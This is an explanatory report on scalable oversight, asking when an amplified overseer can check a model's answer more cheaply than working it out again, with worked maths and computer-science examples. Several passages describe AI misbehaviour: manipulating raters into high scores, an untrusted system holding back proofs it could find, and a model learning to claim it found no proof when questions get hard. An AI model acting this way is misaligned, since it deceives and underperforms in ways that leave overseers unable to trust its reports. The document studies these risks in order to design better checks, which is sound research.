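# Checking an AI System's Answer by Asking an Amplified Assistant Whether It Would Give the Same One

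## What does it mean to ask an amplified system whether it would give the same answer?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. One approach gives the judge, or overseer, AI help. An overseer who can ask a model many questions while working on a problem is slower than the model alone but better at solving problems. The overseer and model together are called an amplified system. This system can check the model's answer by solving the question again from scratch, after which someone compares the two answers. It can also read the model's answer and report whether it would have given the same one. For some questions, reading the answer first takes less work, much as marking a sum can take less time than doing it. For others it saves no work, and reading an answer before judging it also carries risks.

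### Why an overseer needs help

Training a model requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can do this for a game of Go by counting the score, and a person can do it for photograph labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks that neither can judge, which it calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting to see how the economy grows would give a model feedback only once every few years, so it would learn very slowly. The usual alternative is to reward something quick to measure that tends to go along with the real goal, such as how satisfied users say they are. A model under heavy pressure to raise that number may manipulate people into giving high ratings.

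A task can be smaller than an economy and still be too hard for a person to judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a person trying to evaluate a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The person can see the whole board but still can't tell how good the move is.

It also doesn't help much for overseers to rely on what they already know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight protocol had seemed to bring benefits. They suggest that part of the gain came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. That strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as models improve, because nobody checks the model's answer when the overseer defers to it.

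### Amplification and distillation

A model, M, answers a question, Q, quickly and in one go. Christiano and colleagues proposed that a human, H, should instead answer Q with the help of several copies of M. H breaks Q into subquestions, the copies of M answer them, and H combines their replies into a final answer. Hubinger (2020) calls this procedure Amp(M) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, and this report uses the same notation.

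OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person who could not do the whole job might still split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact.

In a smaller example from the 2018 experiments, H wants to know where item x ends up after a fixed shuffle σ of 64 items is applied 20 times. H asks M where x lands after 10 shuffles and gets back some position y. H then asks where y lands after 10 more, and that reply is the answer. In general σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra shuffle at the end when the total is odd. This rule is all H needs to know about how to compute long runs of shuffles.

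Distillation turns the slow system into a fast one. The trainers run Amp(M) on many questions, record its answers, and train M to predict each answer directly from the question. Iterated amplification repeats this process, since an improved M makes Amp(M) better, and Amp(M) then supplies better answers for training. At the start M answers at random, so Amp(M) is no better than the human, H, alone. M learns the easy answers first, and H can then use those to reach slightly harder ones, so the answers M is trained to predict keep changing as it learns.

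Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems of this kind, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. They also trained a second model to imitate the algorithm's decisions, so they had to consult the algorithm less often. The loop needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. M learned almost as quickly through the loop as it did from correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real-world problems in the same way.

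In those experiments, M was always less accurate than Amp(M), as one would expect of a model that learns by imitation, so it made errors that a check could catch. But Amp(M) also made mistakes, because it needed M to get several easier questions right in order to answer one hard question correctly. Its accuracy at a given level of difficulty was slightly below M's accuracy at the level beneath. Agreement with Amp(M) is therefore evidence that an answer is correct, but not proof. Training also rewards only the final answer, so M does not have to follow the steps that H laid out, and it may reach the same answer as Amp(M) through quite different reasoning.

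An amplified system doesn't have to include a human. Ought's *one step amplification*, a programming tutorial, builds a small one out of a language model and a short script. When asked what creatine does to cognition, the system first collects answers to subquestions, such as what cognition is and what side effects creatine has on it. The script then pastes those answers above the original question as background and has the model answer again. Hubinger likewise allows M to replace H some of the time. "Overseer" can therefore mean a person or a trusted program that does the person's job.

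### Three procedures for checking one answer

Suppose M has answered Q, and call its answer A. An overseer with an amplified system to hand can do any of the following.

```
RECOMPUTATION
    B = Amp(M) answers: Q
    return yes if A and B are the same answer, otherwise no

REPRODUCTION CHECK
    return Amp(M)'s yes or no to:
        "Would you have answered A to the question Q?"

QUALITY CHECK
    return Amp(M)'s score for:
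        "How good is A as an answer to the question Q?"
```

In recomputation, the amplified system receives only the question and produces its own answer, which a separate step then compares with the model's. The overseer gets a yes or a no and also a complete second answer, which is useful when the verdict is no. In the reproduction check, the amplified system receives both the question and the model's answer and returns only a yes or a no. The quality check takes the same two inputs and returns a score, and a variant takes two candidate answers and returns the better one. In the reproduction and quality checks, the amplified system reads what the model wrote, so the answer could mislead it.

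The reproduction check and the quality check are easily confused, but they can give different results. In the discussion under William_S's *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), Wei Dai considers an amplified system that searches only a limited set of possible answers, perhaps out of caution. The system might give its highest score to an answer outside that set if it were shown one. A quality check would pass that answer, but a reproduction check, done properly, would reject it because the system would never have come up with it. In the same thread, Rohin Shah draws a similar distinction between two ways of using the amplified system to train M. M can be trained on the system's own answers to the questions, which is usually called imitative amplification, or on the system's ratings of M's answers, which is usually called approval-based amplification.

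"Reproduction check" is not an established term, and no paper on amplification appears to name the procedure or study it by itself. The nearest thing is a footnote on approval-based training in Hubinger's overview, which suggests that the approval signal could be a distance, computed by the human, between the model's answer and what the human would have done before seeing it. The footnote does not specify how the human would find out what they would have done. They could write down their own answer first and then measure the gap, which is recomputation with a graded comparison. Or they could read the model's answer and estimate how far it is from the one they would have reached, which is a reproduction check that gives a distance instead of a yes or no. The two methods could take very different amounts of work.

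Paul Christiano described recomputation more plainly in 2021, while discussing how to train a model to answer honestly using labels from a simple process and a more complex one. Amplification was the main source of the extra complexity. A reader asked whether the complex process would read the simple process's label and accept it if it was correct. Christiano replied that he mostly pictured the complex process labelling the data independently, with the trainers keeping only the examples on which the two labels agreed. The reader then asked whether two labels could count as agreeing if the complex process judged them to be roughly the same. Christiano thought they had to match exactly, because any wrong label left in the data would favour a model that predicts the labellers over one that tells the truth. He suggested getting exact matches by asking narrow questions, such as which of two options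 is better, and judging only when the comparison is clear-cut.

### A worked example

Take the question "What are the prime factors of 8,051?", and suppose that M answers "83 times 97".

To recompute the answer, an amplified system that knows only trial division tries dividing 8,051 by each prime in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5. None of the first 22 primes divides it, but the 23rd, 83, does, leaving 97. Any prime below 83 that divided 97 would also divide 8,051, so 97 is prime and the system is done after 23 divisions. It can then easily compare its result with M's answer, ignoring the order of the factors.

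Given M's answer, the system can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051. It then has to confirm that both numbers are prime. Both are less than 100, so it only needs to try dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The whole check takes one multiplication and at most eight small divisions. The system can reject a wrong answer such as "83 times 87" after the multiplication alone, because the product isn't 8,051.

This arithmetic shows that the answer is correct, but the overseer asked whether Amp(M) would have given it. We can conclude that it would have, because a number has only one set of prime factors and trial division always finds them. When a question has several good answers, or the amplified system often fails to find the good one, showing that an answer is correct doesn't show that the system would have given it.

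The saving also depends on which answer M gives. If M had said "8,051 is prime", the amplified system would have had no factors to multiply. With these elementary methods, it could only divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, until it reached 83 and found the claim false, which takes the same 23 divisions as before.

If the question is instead "How many primes lie below 8,051?", the correct answer is 1,011. The amplified system can quickly reject an answer of 5,000, because about half the numbers in that range are even and 2 is the only even prime. But seeing the answer 1,011 gives it no obvious way to confirm that the count is right, or to rule out 1,010. It has to find the primes and count them, as it would have done if it had never seen M's answer.

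### What the procedures cost

Let *m* be the work needed to run M once, *R* the work for Amp(M) to solve the question again, *E* the work to compare two answers, and *C* the work for Amp(M) to judge an answer it has read. For each answer the overseer checks, recomputation adds *R* + *E* and a reproduction check adds *C*, so the reproduction check takes less work when *C* is less than *R* + *E*. Relative to running the original model, the overheads are (*R* + *E*)/*m* and *C*/*m*. In the factoring example, counting each multiplication or division as one unit and ignoring the comparison, *R* is 23 and *C* is at most 9.

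In the 2018 experiments *R* was modest. One run of the amplified system took between 3 and 10 calls to M, and as many to the model that imitated the human's decisions. The number stayed that low because M had already learned to answer the pieces of a question, so each run split the question only once. Christiano and colleagues reused each answer about ten times in training, so producing the answers roughly doubled the total computation per question. An overseer who recomputes answers after training does not reuse them this way, so each check takes the computation of a full run. If H is a real person, the person's time will probably outweigh all the computation.

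The work of comparing two answers, *E*, is close to zero for numbers and can be large for prose. Two sound essays on the same question will not match word for word, so judging whether they give the same answer may itself need help from the amplified system.

*C* varies the most because it depends on what the checker can skip once it has the answer. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps a model's weights fixed and uses extra computation to propose and judge answers. It measures computation similarly, in tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) relative to a single first proposal. On Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, a simple program that checks plans picked from the same five proposals as well as a learned selector did, and used substantially fewer model tokens.

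*C* is also at most roughly *R* + *E* plus the work of reading the answer, because an amplified system that finds no shortcut in the answer can set it aside, solve the question itself and compare the results. Checking this way takes the full work of recomputation but doesn't give the overseer an independent answer, since the system has already seen M's answer.

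## When is checking a given answer cheaper than working it out?

M's answer saved the amplified system most of the work on the factoring question, but almost none on the question of how many primes are below 8,051. Some limits on the saving apply to every question and can be derived with little more than counting. To state them, we can treat the amplified system as a function, *f*, which always gives the same answer, *f*(*x*), to the same question, *x*. If M's answer is *y*, the check has to decide whether *f*(*x*) = *y*.

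### How much an answer can save

The limits assume that each question has one fixed answer, although real systems may answer differently from one run to the next. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. They also assume that the checker sees the question and the answer but not the reasoning behind it, and that its verdict must be right for every answer M could give, including wrong ones. Work is measured in the worst case, which is the hardest question of a given size with the most awkward answer.

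The amplified system may not use the most efficient method, so let *T* be the least work needed by any method that always computes *f* correctly. *T* is at most *R*, the work the amplified system does when it solves the question again. Let *C* be the least work needed by any check that meets the assumptions. As before, one such check is to ignore *y*, solve the question again and compare the answers, so *C* is at most *T* + *E*.

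Suppose *f* only ever answers "yes" or "no". Anyone with a reliable check can then compute *f*(*x*) without M by running the check on the question *x* and the answer "yes". If the check accepts, *f*(*x*) is "yes", and if it rejects, *f*(*x*) is "no". Since one run of the check computes *f*(*x*), the check can't take less than *T*. Seeing M's "yes" saves no work in the worst case, because the checker could have supplied that answer itself.

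The same trick works on longer answers, but it takes more runs of the check:

```
for each possible answer y except the last:
    if the check accepts y as the answer to x, return y
return the last possible answer
```

An answer of *k* bits (zeros and ones) has 2ᵏ possible values, so this loop runs the check at most 2ᵏ − 1 times. Leaving aside the small effort of listing the candidates, *T* is at most (2ᵏ − 1) × *C*, which means that

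*C* ≥ *T* / (2ᵏ − 1).

For a multiple-choice question with four options, *k* is 2 bits, so checking an answer takes at least a third as much work as finding it. This lower limit falls to 1/1,023 of the work for a ten-bit answer and about a millionth for a twenty-bit answer. For an answer as long as a paragraph, the limit is so low that it rules out almost nothing.

The number of possible answers limits how much work checking can save, and a bicycle lock with four dials reaches that limit. It has 10,000 combinations. Someone who has been told the right one can confirm it in a single try, while someone starting from nothing may need 9,999 tries to identify it. But a long answer doesn't guarantee that checking will take less work. If the amplified system always wrote "yes" or "no" followed by a thousand zeros, the zeros wouldn't make its answers any easier to check.

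These limits matter for a reproduction check because a real system can return a verdict no matter how little work it has done. Suppose no method can settle the hardest yes-or-no questions of some kind in less than an hour. If an amplified system reads M's "yes" and agrees within a minute on every question of that kind, it must be wrong about some of them. It might still be right about most of the questions people ask, since many are easier than the hardest ones, but the overseer would need other evidence for that.

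### Two checks that save a lot of work

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a well-known example of a large saving in the late 1970s. It concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, U and V, by the schoolbook method takes *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries in the result, or *n*³ altogether. When *n* is 1,000, that comes to a billion. If M gives a third matrix, W, as the product, Freivalds' test checks it like this:

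```
ONE ROUND OF FREIVALDS' TEST
    pick a column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 at random
    compute V times r, then U times the result
    compute W times r
    if the two columns differ, reject W
```

In the lecture notes *Randomness in Computing*, Raskhodnikova (2022) counts three products of a matrix and a column in each round. Each product takes *n*² multiplications, so a round takes about 3 million when *n* is 1,000. The check has to multiply V by r first and then multiply U by the result, because multiplying U by V first would mean working out the whole product again.

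If W is correct, the two columns always agree, so the test never rejects it. If W is wrong, the error matrix D = UV − W has a nonzero entry *d* in some column *j*. The two columns differ by D times r. In the row that contains *d*, that difference is *d* times the *j*th entry of r, plus terms that don't depend on that entry. Changing that entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference by *d*, so at most one of the two values can make the difference zero. Each round therefore has at least an even chance of catching the error.

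For example, let U have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let V have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose M has 9 as its last entry instead of 8. If r is (1, 0), U(Vr) and Mr are both (4, 10), so the test misses the mistake. If r is (0, 1), U(Vr) is (4, 8) and Mr is (4, 9), so the test rejects M.

Twenty rounds with fresh random columns bring the chance of a false acceptance below one in a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. They take 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the billion that the schoolbook method needs. A fairer comparison would be with a faster method, such as Strassen's, which Raskhodnikova lists. It takes time proportional to about *n*²·⁸¹. At this size it needs somewhat under 300 million multiplications, between four and five times as many as the twenty rounds.

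The saving depends on choosing r at random. If M could predict r before answering, it could give a wrong W whose errors cancel when multiplied by r, so the overseer should pick r only after seeing W. Raskhodnikova notes that the fastest known check without randomness takes as long as multiplying the matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) calls it a longstanding challenge to remove even part of the randomness while staying faster than multiplication.

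As with the factors of 8,051, the test shows only that the answer is correct. An amplified system that sometimes makes mistakes when multiplying matrices might not have given that answer.

An overseer who can accept a nearly right answer may need even less work. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) describes checks that don't read the whole answer. One of them tests whether a program has sorted a list. In a list of a million different numbers, the checker picks an entry at random and looks for it by binary search. It starts in the middle and moves left if the target is smaller or right if it is larger, halving the range each time. If the list is sorted, the search will reach the entry within about 20 steps, so a failed search shows that the list is out of order.

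Any two entries that pass this test are in the right order. Their searches start at the same place and separate at a number that is larger than one of them and no larger than the other, so the smaller entry lies to the left. So if 99% of the entries would pass, 99% of the list is in order. If more than 1% would fail, the chance that 300 random searches all succeed is under 5%. Those searches take about 6,000 comparisons, while sorting the list takes nearly 20 million. The checker also has to search the returned list for some random numbers from the original, in case the program has sorted the wrong numbers.

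This check will probably miss a single misplaced entry. That may not matter in a mailing list, but it could matter a great deal in a ranking of patients by how urgently they need surgery.

### Checkers that question the program

Both of those checks use facts about one particular task. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) gives a general account of what a check on a program should achieve. Its program checker can run the program on other inputs as well as the one in question, so it closely resembles an overseer who consults copies of a model.

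Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, set out the definition. A checker for a function *f* receives an input *x* and a program P that is supposed to compute *f*. It may make random choices, and its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 2/3.
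- If P gives the wrong answer on *x*, the checker accepts with probability at most 1/3.

Running the checker many times and taking a majority vote makes both kinds of error rare. Mori and Itoh point out that the verdict concerns only the output of the program P on the chosen input *x*. If P is right on *x* but wrong on another input, the definition permits either verdict.

Bellare and Goldwasser describe a conversation between a prover and a verifier that also works as a check on a program, and it shows how the extra inputs help. A number is a square modulo N if it leaves the same remainder as some *y*² when divided by N. Modulo 15, leaving out numbers that share a factor with 15, the squares are 1 and 4. Suppose P answers that 2 is not a square. The checker picks a random number *r* and tosses a coin to decide whether to ask P about *r*² or 2*r*². Modulo 15, *r*² is always 1 or 4 and 2*r*²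 is always 2 or 8, so the checker can always tell from a correct program's replies how the coin landed.

Suppose P answers, wrongly, that 4 is not a square. The checker asks about *r*² or 4*r*². Each is equally likely to be 1 or 4, so P's reply can't depend on the coin and matches it only half the time. After twenty rounds, P has less than a one in a million chance of passing. Anyone can list the squares modulo 15, but the method is useful when N has hundreds of digits and nobody knows its factors.

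A checker with this much freedom might compute *f* itself. Blum and Kannan rule this out by requiring the checker's running time, not counting the program's, to grow more slowly than that of any program for *f*. Ergün and colleagues explain that the rule is meant to make the checker different from every correct program for *f*, since it has to be faster than all of them. Running the same program twice would catch an intermittent hardware fault, but a mistake in the program would produce the same wrong answer both times.

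The rule doesn't contradict the limit on yes-or-no questions, because that limit applies to all the work, including the program's. Checking one answer about squares in twenty rounds means running P twenty more times. In the terms used for the overseer, *C*/*m* would be at least 20, which is more than the 3 to 10 calls to M that Christiano and colleagues needed to run their amplified system once. A checker in this sense can be very reliable and still take more computation than working out the answer again.

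The comparison with amplification is close. M corresponds to P, because it is trained to compute the same function as the amplified system. The human, H, corresponds to the checker, doing little of the work and putting most of the questions to M. But H may not satisfy the second condition. In the earlier task of finding where an item lands after 20 shuffles, H splits the shuffles into two runs of 10. If M has learned the wrong shuffle and applies it consistently, two runs of 10 give the same position as one run of 20, so H's answer matches M's and both are wrong.

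In Blum and Kannan's definition, *f* is fixed independently of P, so their checker has to catch a program that is consistently wrong. In a reproduction check, *f* is whatever the amplified system would answer, which depends on M. To catch the wrong shuffle, H would have to compare some of M's replies with the actual shuffle, for instance by asking where items land after a single step. If M got single steps right but longer runs wrong, H would also have to check that the longer runs agree with the single steps.

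Bellare and Goldwasser stress that a program's reply to one question doesn't depend on what the checker asked earlier, whereas a dishonest prover can adapt its replies to earlier questions. Some checkers work only because a program can't adapt in this way. A single copy of M questioned in one long conversation behaves more like a prover, so an overseer who wants to use a program checker should put each question to a fresh copy, which behaves more like a program because it has seen none of the earlier questions.

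### Getting evidence from yes-or-no replies

A bare "yes" can be as hard to check as the original question is to answer, but M can often add evidence that makes checking easier. If the question is whether a school can timetable its lessons without any clashes, M can supply a full timetable, and the overseer only has to check it for clashes. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a witness. Deciding whether a witness exists is a decision problem, and finding one is a search problem. The class NP contains the decision problems in which every true "yes" has a witness of reasonable length that a computer can test quickly.

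Even if M gives only yes-or-no answers, the overseer can often build a witness by asking about one slot at a time. The first question is whether a clash-free timetable exists with maths in the first slot on Monday. If M answers "yes", the overseer keeps maths there and asks about the next slot; otherwise, the overseer tries another subject. At the end the overseer has a complete timetable and can check it directly. Any mistakes M makes along the way can't lead to a false acceptance, because a timetable with a clash fails the final check.

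In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano uses the same idea to extract a mathematical proof from a system he doesn't trust to write one. He asks whether a proof of some length exists that begins with 0, then whether one exists that begins with 1, and continues this way through the proof, using up to two questions per bit. He also mentions a less direct method that could recover a trillion-bit proof with about 80 questions.

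Bellare and Goldwasser note that yes-or-no replies are enough to find witnesses in polynomial time for all the NP-complete problems. These are the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Polynomial time can still mean a lot of extra work. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar studied satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They showed that if such settings could be found from yes-or-no replies in time nearly proportional to the formula's length, there would be a much faster method than any now known for every problem in NP, which is unlikely.

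The overseer also has to ask the questions in sequence, because each depends on the earlier replies. In *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) answer yes for ordinary step-by-step computation but find the answer much less clear for fast parallel computation. So an overseer who can run a thousand copies of M at once may still have to wait for the replies one after another.

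For some problems the method may not work at all. Bellare and Goldwasser prove that NP contains problems for which no fast procedure can turn yes-or-no replies into witnesses, whichever kind of witness one chooses. The proof assumes that guessing a witness still helps computers that have a doubly exponential amount of time. It starts from a problem in which only about log *n* of all the questions up to length *n* could have the answer "yes", and a computer can quickly tell which ones those are.

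Suppose a fast procedure could find witnesses for this problem by asking yes-or-no questions. A computer could then run the procedure and supply the answers itself. It would answer "no" to any question outside the handful and, for any question inside it, split the run in two to try both answers. With about log *n* such splits, the number of runs stays manageable, and in one of them every answer is correct. If the original question had a witness, that run would find it, and the computer could test it. The computer would then have solved the problem quickly by itself, but Bellare and Goldwasser had chosen a problem too hard for that.

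A similar argument, under a slightly stronger assumption, shows that some problems in NP have no program checker. For such a problem, an overseer can't reliably check the answer to a hard question in polynomial time by questioning the program.

Squares modulo N may be a natural example of the gap between deciding and proving. A number *y* proves that *x* is a square if *y*² and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by N, but a program that only answers "yes" or "no" doesn't supply *y*. Bellare and Goldwasser say that every known way of proving that a number is a square requires the ability to factor N, unless N has a special form. The coin-tossing method confirms that a number is not a square using only yes-or-no replies, so for a general N, the negative answer is the only one such a program is known to be able to prove.

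### Answers that are hard to confirm

More often, the negative answer is harder to check. A valid timetable proves that one exists, but when M answers that none exists, there may be no comparably short proof. The checker then has to rule out every possible timetable, and M's "no" doesn't show where to start. Sometimes there is a simple reason, such as one candidate taking eleven exams at a school with only ten exam slots. But no known kind of short proof covers every such "no", and most computer scientists believe that none exists for NP-complete problems.

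A valid witness therefore proves that the answer is "yes", but an invalid or missing one doesn't prove that the answer is "no", because M may have failed to find a witness that exists.

How much this matters depends on what the checker knows. The amplified system in the earlier example needed 23 divisions to reject M's claim that 8,051 is prime, because it could only look for factors. Someone who knows a theorem of Fermat's can test the claim without finding a factor. If *p* is an odd prime, then 2 raised to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so the number isn't prime. With repeated squaring, this calculation takes 12 squarings and a few doublings, which is not much less work than 23 divisions. For a number with a hundred digits, though, a few hundred squarings replace more trial divisions than any computer could do. This evidence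 also works in only one direction. A remainder of 1 doesn't prove that a number is prime, because some composite numbers leave the same remainder.

When M answers "this is the best move" in a game, it implies that no other move is better. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points or passes, so based on the number of possible answers alone, checking a move could take up to 361 times less work than finding it. But the move itself doesn't provide a way to achieve that saving. Even the weaker claim that a move wins has no short witness in general, because the player needs a good reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has 20 sensible options at each turn, following the game through five of those turns means looking at 3.2 million lines of play. Interactive proofs and debate are designed to avoid this by having the checker follow only a few lines.

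The answer "I found no proof" describes the result of M's search, not whether a proof exists. If someone later produces a proof, that refutes "no proof exists", but M may still have been honest in saying it found none. The amplified system might also have failed to find one. To find out whether it would have failed, the overseer generally has to run its search, which means recomputing the answer.

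Christiano relied on this asymmetry in his 2010 thought experiment. A filter checks any proof the untrusted system produces and tells the human only whether it was valid. The system can't falsely claim success, so its only way to deceive the human is to hold back a proof it could have found. Christiano proposed to prevent this by punishing the system whenever it produced no valid proof. After readers objected, he added a note to the post saying the scheme does not work at all.

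An overseer who checks only the answers that are easy to check would have a similar problem. The overseer would check every proof M offered, but not its claims to have found none. If training penalised M for each invalid proof but almost never for giving up too early, M could learn to report that it had found no proof whenever a question was hard.

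## What if the system could have given many different answers?

The limits on what an answer can save assumed that the amplified system always gives the same answer to the same question. Language models usually don't. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible token and samples the next token from those probabilities, so two runs on the same question can differ as early as the first word. If the amplified system could have written thousands of different essays for the same request, it is not obvious what it means to ask whether it "would have given" M's answer.

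### How often two runs agree

Suppose the system gives the first possible answer with probability *p*₁, the second with probability *p*₂, and so on. Two independent runs both give the first answer with probability *p*₁², so the chance that they agree on any answer is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

If a system has 100 equally likely answers, two runs give the same answer 1% of the time. Even if one answer comes up in 70% of runs and thirty others in 1% each, two runs agree slightly less than half the time (0.7² + 30 × 0.01² = 0.493).

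Suppose distillation has worked perfectly, so M gives each of the 100 answers exactly as often as Amp(M) does. Recomputation with an exact comparison still rejects 99% of M's answers, and none of those rejections indicates a fault. This problem arises with essays, computer code and plans, but not with questions that have one right answer, such as what the factors of 8,051 are.

The overseer could try to remove the randomness, either by having the system always take the most likely token or by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Even then, runs don't always repeat. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order, as a busy server may do, can change the total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model always took the most likely token, yet 1,000 runs on one prompt produced 80 different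 texts. With effort, engineers can make runs more repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on one type of chip without a single difference. However, *LLM-42* (2026) measured an overhead of up to 56% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular program for running models.

Making the system's runs repeatable wouldn't solve the overseer's problem. A repeatable system with 100 equally good essays to choose from produces the same one on every run. M also picks one, but nothing coordinates the two choices, so they match about 1% of the time.

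So the overseer needs a looser question, such as "Would you give something equivalent?" Suppose the system has 100 equally likely travel plans, of which 60 go by train and 40 by air. If the overseer compares only the means of transport, the chance of agreement rises from 1% to 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. But a train journey with an impossible connection can also pass this comparison, even though the system would never have proposed it. As the overseer ignores more differences, false rejections become less common and false acceptances more common. Asking narrow questions, as Christiano suggests, avoids the problem by leaving few answers to choose from.

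A language model can also score how nearly equivalent two answers are. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) uses such scores in training, where each question has a reference answer. The model writes its own answer, and the method measures how likely the model then is to give the reference answer. In one example, where the reference answer is 14, an answer of 14 scored 0.752, higher than any other answer. Since even this exact match scored well below 1, an overseer could only compare such scores with each other. The method also needs the model to write its own answer first, so for an overseer it amounts to recomputation with a graded comparison.

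### Scoring an answer that is already written

The other option is to ask "How likely are you to give this answer?" The simplest way to find out is to run the system until the answer turns up. An answer with a small probability *p* takes 1/*p* runs on average, but the overseer has a 37% chance of not seeing it in that many runs, and needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. That means 300 runs for an answer with a probability of 1%. Long answers can take far more runs. If the system gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

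A single language model offers a much faster way. The overseer feeds it the question followed by the answer, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer in light of everything before it. If the question is *x* and the answer *y* has *n* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

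An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. The model can compute all three probabilities in one pass because every token of the answer is already there. When it writes an answer, it has to choose each token before it can start on the next.

This saves time, even though the model does roughly the same calculations for each token whether it is reading or writing. To write each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, from its memory. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, explain that these transfers, not the calculations, limit the speed of writing. When the model reads, one fetch serves every token in the text. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in practice at three to five times as many tokens per second. The gain isn't larger partly because a busy server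 already shares each fetch among many users' requests. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters, running on one chip, took between 159 and 179 milliseconds to score text in a context of about 1,500 tokens.

Scoring an answer with a checker the same size as M takes about as much arithmetic as M used to write it, and less time. A checker fifty times larger needs about fifty times the arithmetic.

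A probability of 1 in 38,000 is hard to interpret, because everything the system writes at that length may be just as improbable. The overseer could score some of the system's own answers to the same question and see whether M's answer scores in the same range. Even so, a harmless choice of words can lower a score. *RLPR* (2025) found that multiplying the token probabilities made the score too sensitive to synonyms, even after adjusting for length by taking the *n*th root. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token answer have a probability of 0.9 and the tenth, an unusual synonym, has 0.01. The tenth root of the product is 0.57, compared with 0.9 if the tenth token had been like the others. *RLPR* uses the ordinary average instead, which falls only to 0.81 but isn't the probability of the answer.

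The necessary probabilities may also be unavailable. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some commercial services report probabilities for the tokens a model generates but not for text that a user supplies. As a substitute, the study asked two models from such services whether the context supported a proposed action and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. It warns that this method is not equivalent to scoring the supplied text. The same substitute would work for a reproduction check only to the extent that models can state what they would have answered.

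### A large model checking a small one's draft

Scoring is already in everyday use as a check in speculative decoding. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens of a text, and a large model checks them all in one pass. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes the large model's task as verifying whether it could have generated the draft itself, which is very close to a reproduction check.

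If the large model always takes its most likely token, it can keep a drafted token that matches its own choice. When it chooses at random, requiring a match would reject far too much, as it did with the essays, so Leviathan and colleagues use a different rule. Let *q* be the probability the small model gave to the token it drafted, and *p* the probability the large model gives to that token.

```
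CHECKING ONE DRAFTED TOKEN
    if q is no larger than p, keep the token
    otherwise keep it with probability p/q
    if it is rejected:
        discard the rest of the draft
        draw a replacement from the tokens the small model
            underrates, in proportion to the shortfall p − q
```

For example, suppose the next word can only be "sunny" or "rainy". The small model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the large model gives each 0.5. The small model drafts "sunny" too often, so the check keeps it with probability 5/7, which makes the final probability of "sunny" 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The check always keeps a drafted "rainy", which happens with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the check rejects "sunny" and replaces it with "rainy", the only word to which the small model gives too little probability. The final probability of "rainy" is therefore 0.3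 + 0.2 = 0.5, so both words have the same probabilities as if the large model had written the text alone.

The same thing happens with any number of tokens. Both models' probabilities add up to 1, so the small model overrates some tokens by the same total amount that it underrates others. The rule removes exactly the excess and uses it to fill the shortfall. A poor draft slows the process but can't change the probabilities of the final text.

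The chance that the check keeps a drafted token is the overlap between the two models, which is the sum of the smaller of *p* and *q* over all possible tokens. In the weather example it is 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8. If both models spread their probability evenly over the same 100 tokens, the overlap is 1 and the check keeps every drafted token, whereas comparing two separate draws would reject 99% of them. The check avoids these false rejections because it can reject a token only if the small model produces it more often than the large model would.

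Each pass of the large model also supplies one token of its own, either a replacement for the first rejected token or an extra one at the end of a fully accepted draft. With four drafted tokens, each with an independent 80% chance of acceptance, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36.

With *d* drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of *a*, the large model produces an average of (1 − *a*ᵈ⁺¹)/(1 − *a*) tokens per pass. Without drafting, it would need a pass for every token.

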